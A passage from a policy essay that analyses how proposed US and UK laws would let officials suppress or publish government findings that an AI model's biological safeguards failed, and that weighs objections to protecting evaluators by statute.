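The company would also have to publish a risk report by launch day and could not knowingly give a false impression in it. If it claimed that its biological safeguards worked, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It could still remove passages to protect public safety if it described the cuts and gave reasons. The commerce secretary could stop the launch with an emergency order, according to Crowell & Moring, but in this scenario he would be unlikely to issue one.

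The NSA bill would give government testers access to the model without the company's agreement. An official who wanted the launch to go ahead could then let the review deadline pass, after which the company could release the model. A handful of cleared officials would know, but MeriTalk's account of the bill mentions no duty to publish.

Of the proposals, ARI's blueprint makes it hardest for the company to prevent the finding, because the company can't refuse the examination. Examiners would have to report an imminent risk of severe harm immediately. Named senior officials could then halt the launch for 72 hours, and would have to go to court to extend the halt. A court case would leave a record, but only if an official chose to act. The blueprint limits the government's emergency powers over a company more carefully than its freedom not to act.

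Nguyen and colleagues describe a system in which an evaluator outside government would publish an unclassified rating. Customers might learn that the biological safeguards had failed, but not how. Because a minister could try to classify even the rating, Nguyen and colleagues want the limits of classification set before the first sensitive result arrives. But they name no law that would enforce those limits, and they don't specify who would approve a rating for publication.

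In Britain today, the minister could lawfully take over the decision in a conversation with the institute's director. Testers, a few officials and the developer would know, and most of them would owe the developer or the Crown a duty of confidence. The law proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute might have brought the model in for testing earlier, leaving more time to fix the problem, but compulsory access alone would not change who controls the report.

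A fairly small addition to H.R. 9363 would make suppression much harder. Congress could require the director to report any serious safeguard failure within 48 hours to the senior member of each party on each of the two committees that oversee the center. Four more people, at least two of them from outside the president's party, would then know of the failure with about five days left before the launch. They would not need the dangerous details. To suppress the finding, the secretary would have to tell the director to break the law, which would give the director a good reason to refuse.

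Congress could also require advance notice before a dismissal, but a president may not comply. The law requires 30 days' notice to Congress before a president dismisses an inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct inside a federal agency. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice.

### Why developers want a stronger center

Developers have been among the center's supporters. OpenAI lobbied for it during the 2026 halt in publication, and ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would at first submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release, and review would later become a condition of selling them in the United States.

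This weakens the claim that a stronger testing body would necessarily drive companies away. Companies appear to value skilled testers and predictable procedures. ARI claims that the administration has been "regularly preventing" model releases on unspecified criteria. If that is even partly true, a company might much prefer a known test run by a known office.

But companies that support a stronger center do not necessarily support an independent one. More staff and money for the center would help companies find flaws before launch, even if every result stayed confidential. A federal system could also replace rules they like less. DLA Piper writes that the draft Great American AI Act could override several state laws on developers, including three aimed at the makers of the most advanced models. A 30-day review also does less harm to a company with billions in revenue than to a small rival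 that needs its next product to survive.

A developer's position on publication would be better evidence of whether it wants an independent evaluator. If it does, it could support a clause letting the center publish a failure rate without the developer's consent. If it wanted only a well-funded evaluator, it would ask for more money for the center and keep the consent rule.

### Objections to protection by statute

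Critics of codification argue that a law written in 2026 will be a poor fit for the models of 2030. The drafts partly support them. The Great American AI Act lists 27 duties for the director, including helping to curate a list of occupations for job training. Its rule on consultation refers to evaluations in a paragraph that actually deals with standards. H.R. 9363 gives its proposed center one name in the text and another in the table of contents. Such mistakes are easy to fix in a draft, but after enactment Congress would have to amend the law.

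Statutes are hard to change, which is a good reason to keep technical detail out of them. H.R. 9363 sensibly lets officials define the systems it covers and update that definition. The rules that protect independence don't need to change with the technology. For example, a rule on whether a minister may rewrite an evaluator's conclusion can be the same for a model that writes text and one that runs a laboratory.

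Statutory bodies may also hire slowly, because civil service rules can delay appointments and cap pay. H.R. 9363 would speed up some hiring by letting the commerce secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside those rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed letting the center hire as many experts as it needed, then withdrew the amendment. The larger draft doesn't limit the number of experts. Both texts give these appointments to the secretary, so the center would recruit faster but its staff would be under more political control. Congress could avoid this by giving the same hiring powers to the director instead.

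The most serious objection is that publication could damage developers' trust. As long as access is voluntary, a company that fears publication can withhold its next model, and the government would then know less than before. The UK institute has published unflattering results about OpenAI's models and continued to test them, which suggests that the danger is real but limited. A duty to publish only the failure rate would reduce the risk further, and a company that withdrew over that would give its customers reason to doubt its models. If many companies withdrew, Congress would have to choose between secrecy and compulsory access, and the FRONTIER Act and the NSA bill already rely on compulsion.

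An evaluator that ministers can't direct might also become unaccountable. Its staff could publish a mistaken finding that cuts a company's value by billions, without having to answer to voters. Nguyen and colleagues concede that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence, because the science of testing is immature. But giving ministers the power to suppress mistaken findings would also let them suppress correct ones. Published replies, repeat tests and hearings before a legislative committee would be safer. A government that disagreed with a report could also let the launch go ahead and defend its decision in public.

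Finally, a legislature can repeal any statute. Repeal takes a public vote, but three of these proposals would expire without one. If all three became law in January 2027, the center in the Great American AI Act would lose its legal basis in January 2030, a year into the next president's term. An official who disliked the center would only have to persuade Congress not to renew it. H.R. 9363 would lapse in January 2032 and ARI's system in January 2036.

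Expiry dates can make legislators correct an outdated law, and ARI would have the government's auditors review each function before it expires. But an approaching renewal vote puts the same pressure on a director as an annual budget. Congress could put an expiry date on the list of tasks and funding levels while making the rules on dismissal and publication permanent.
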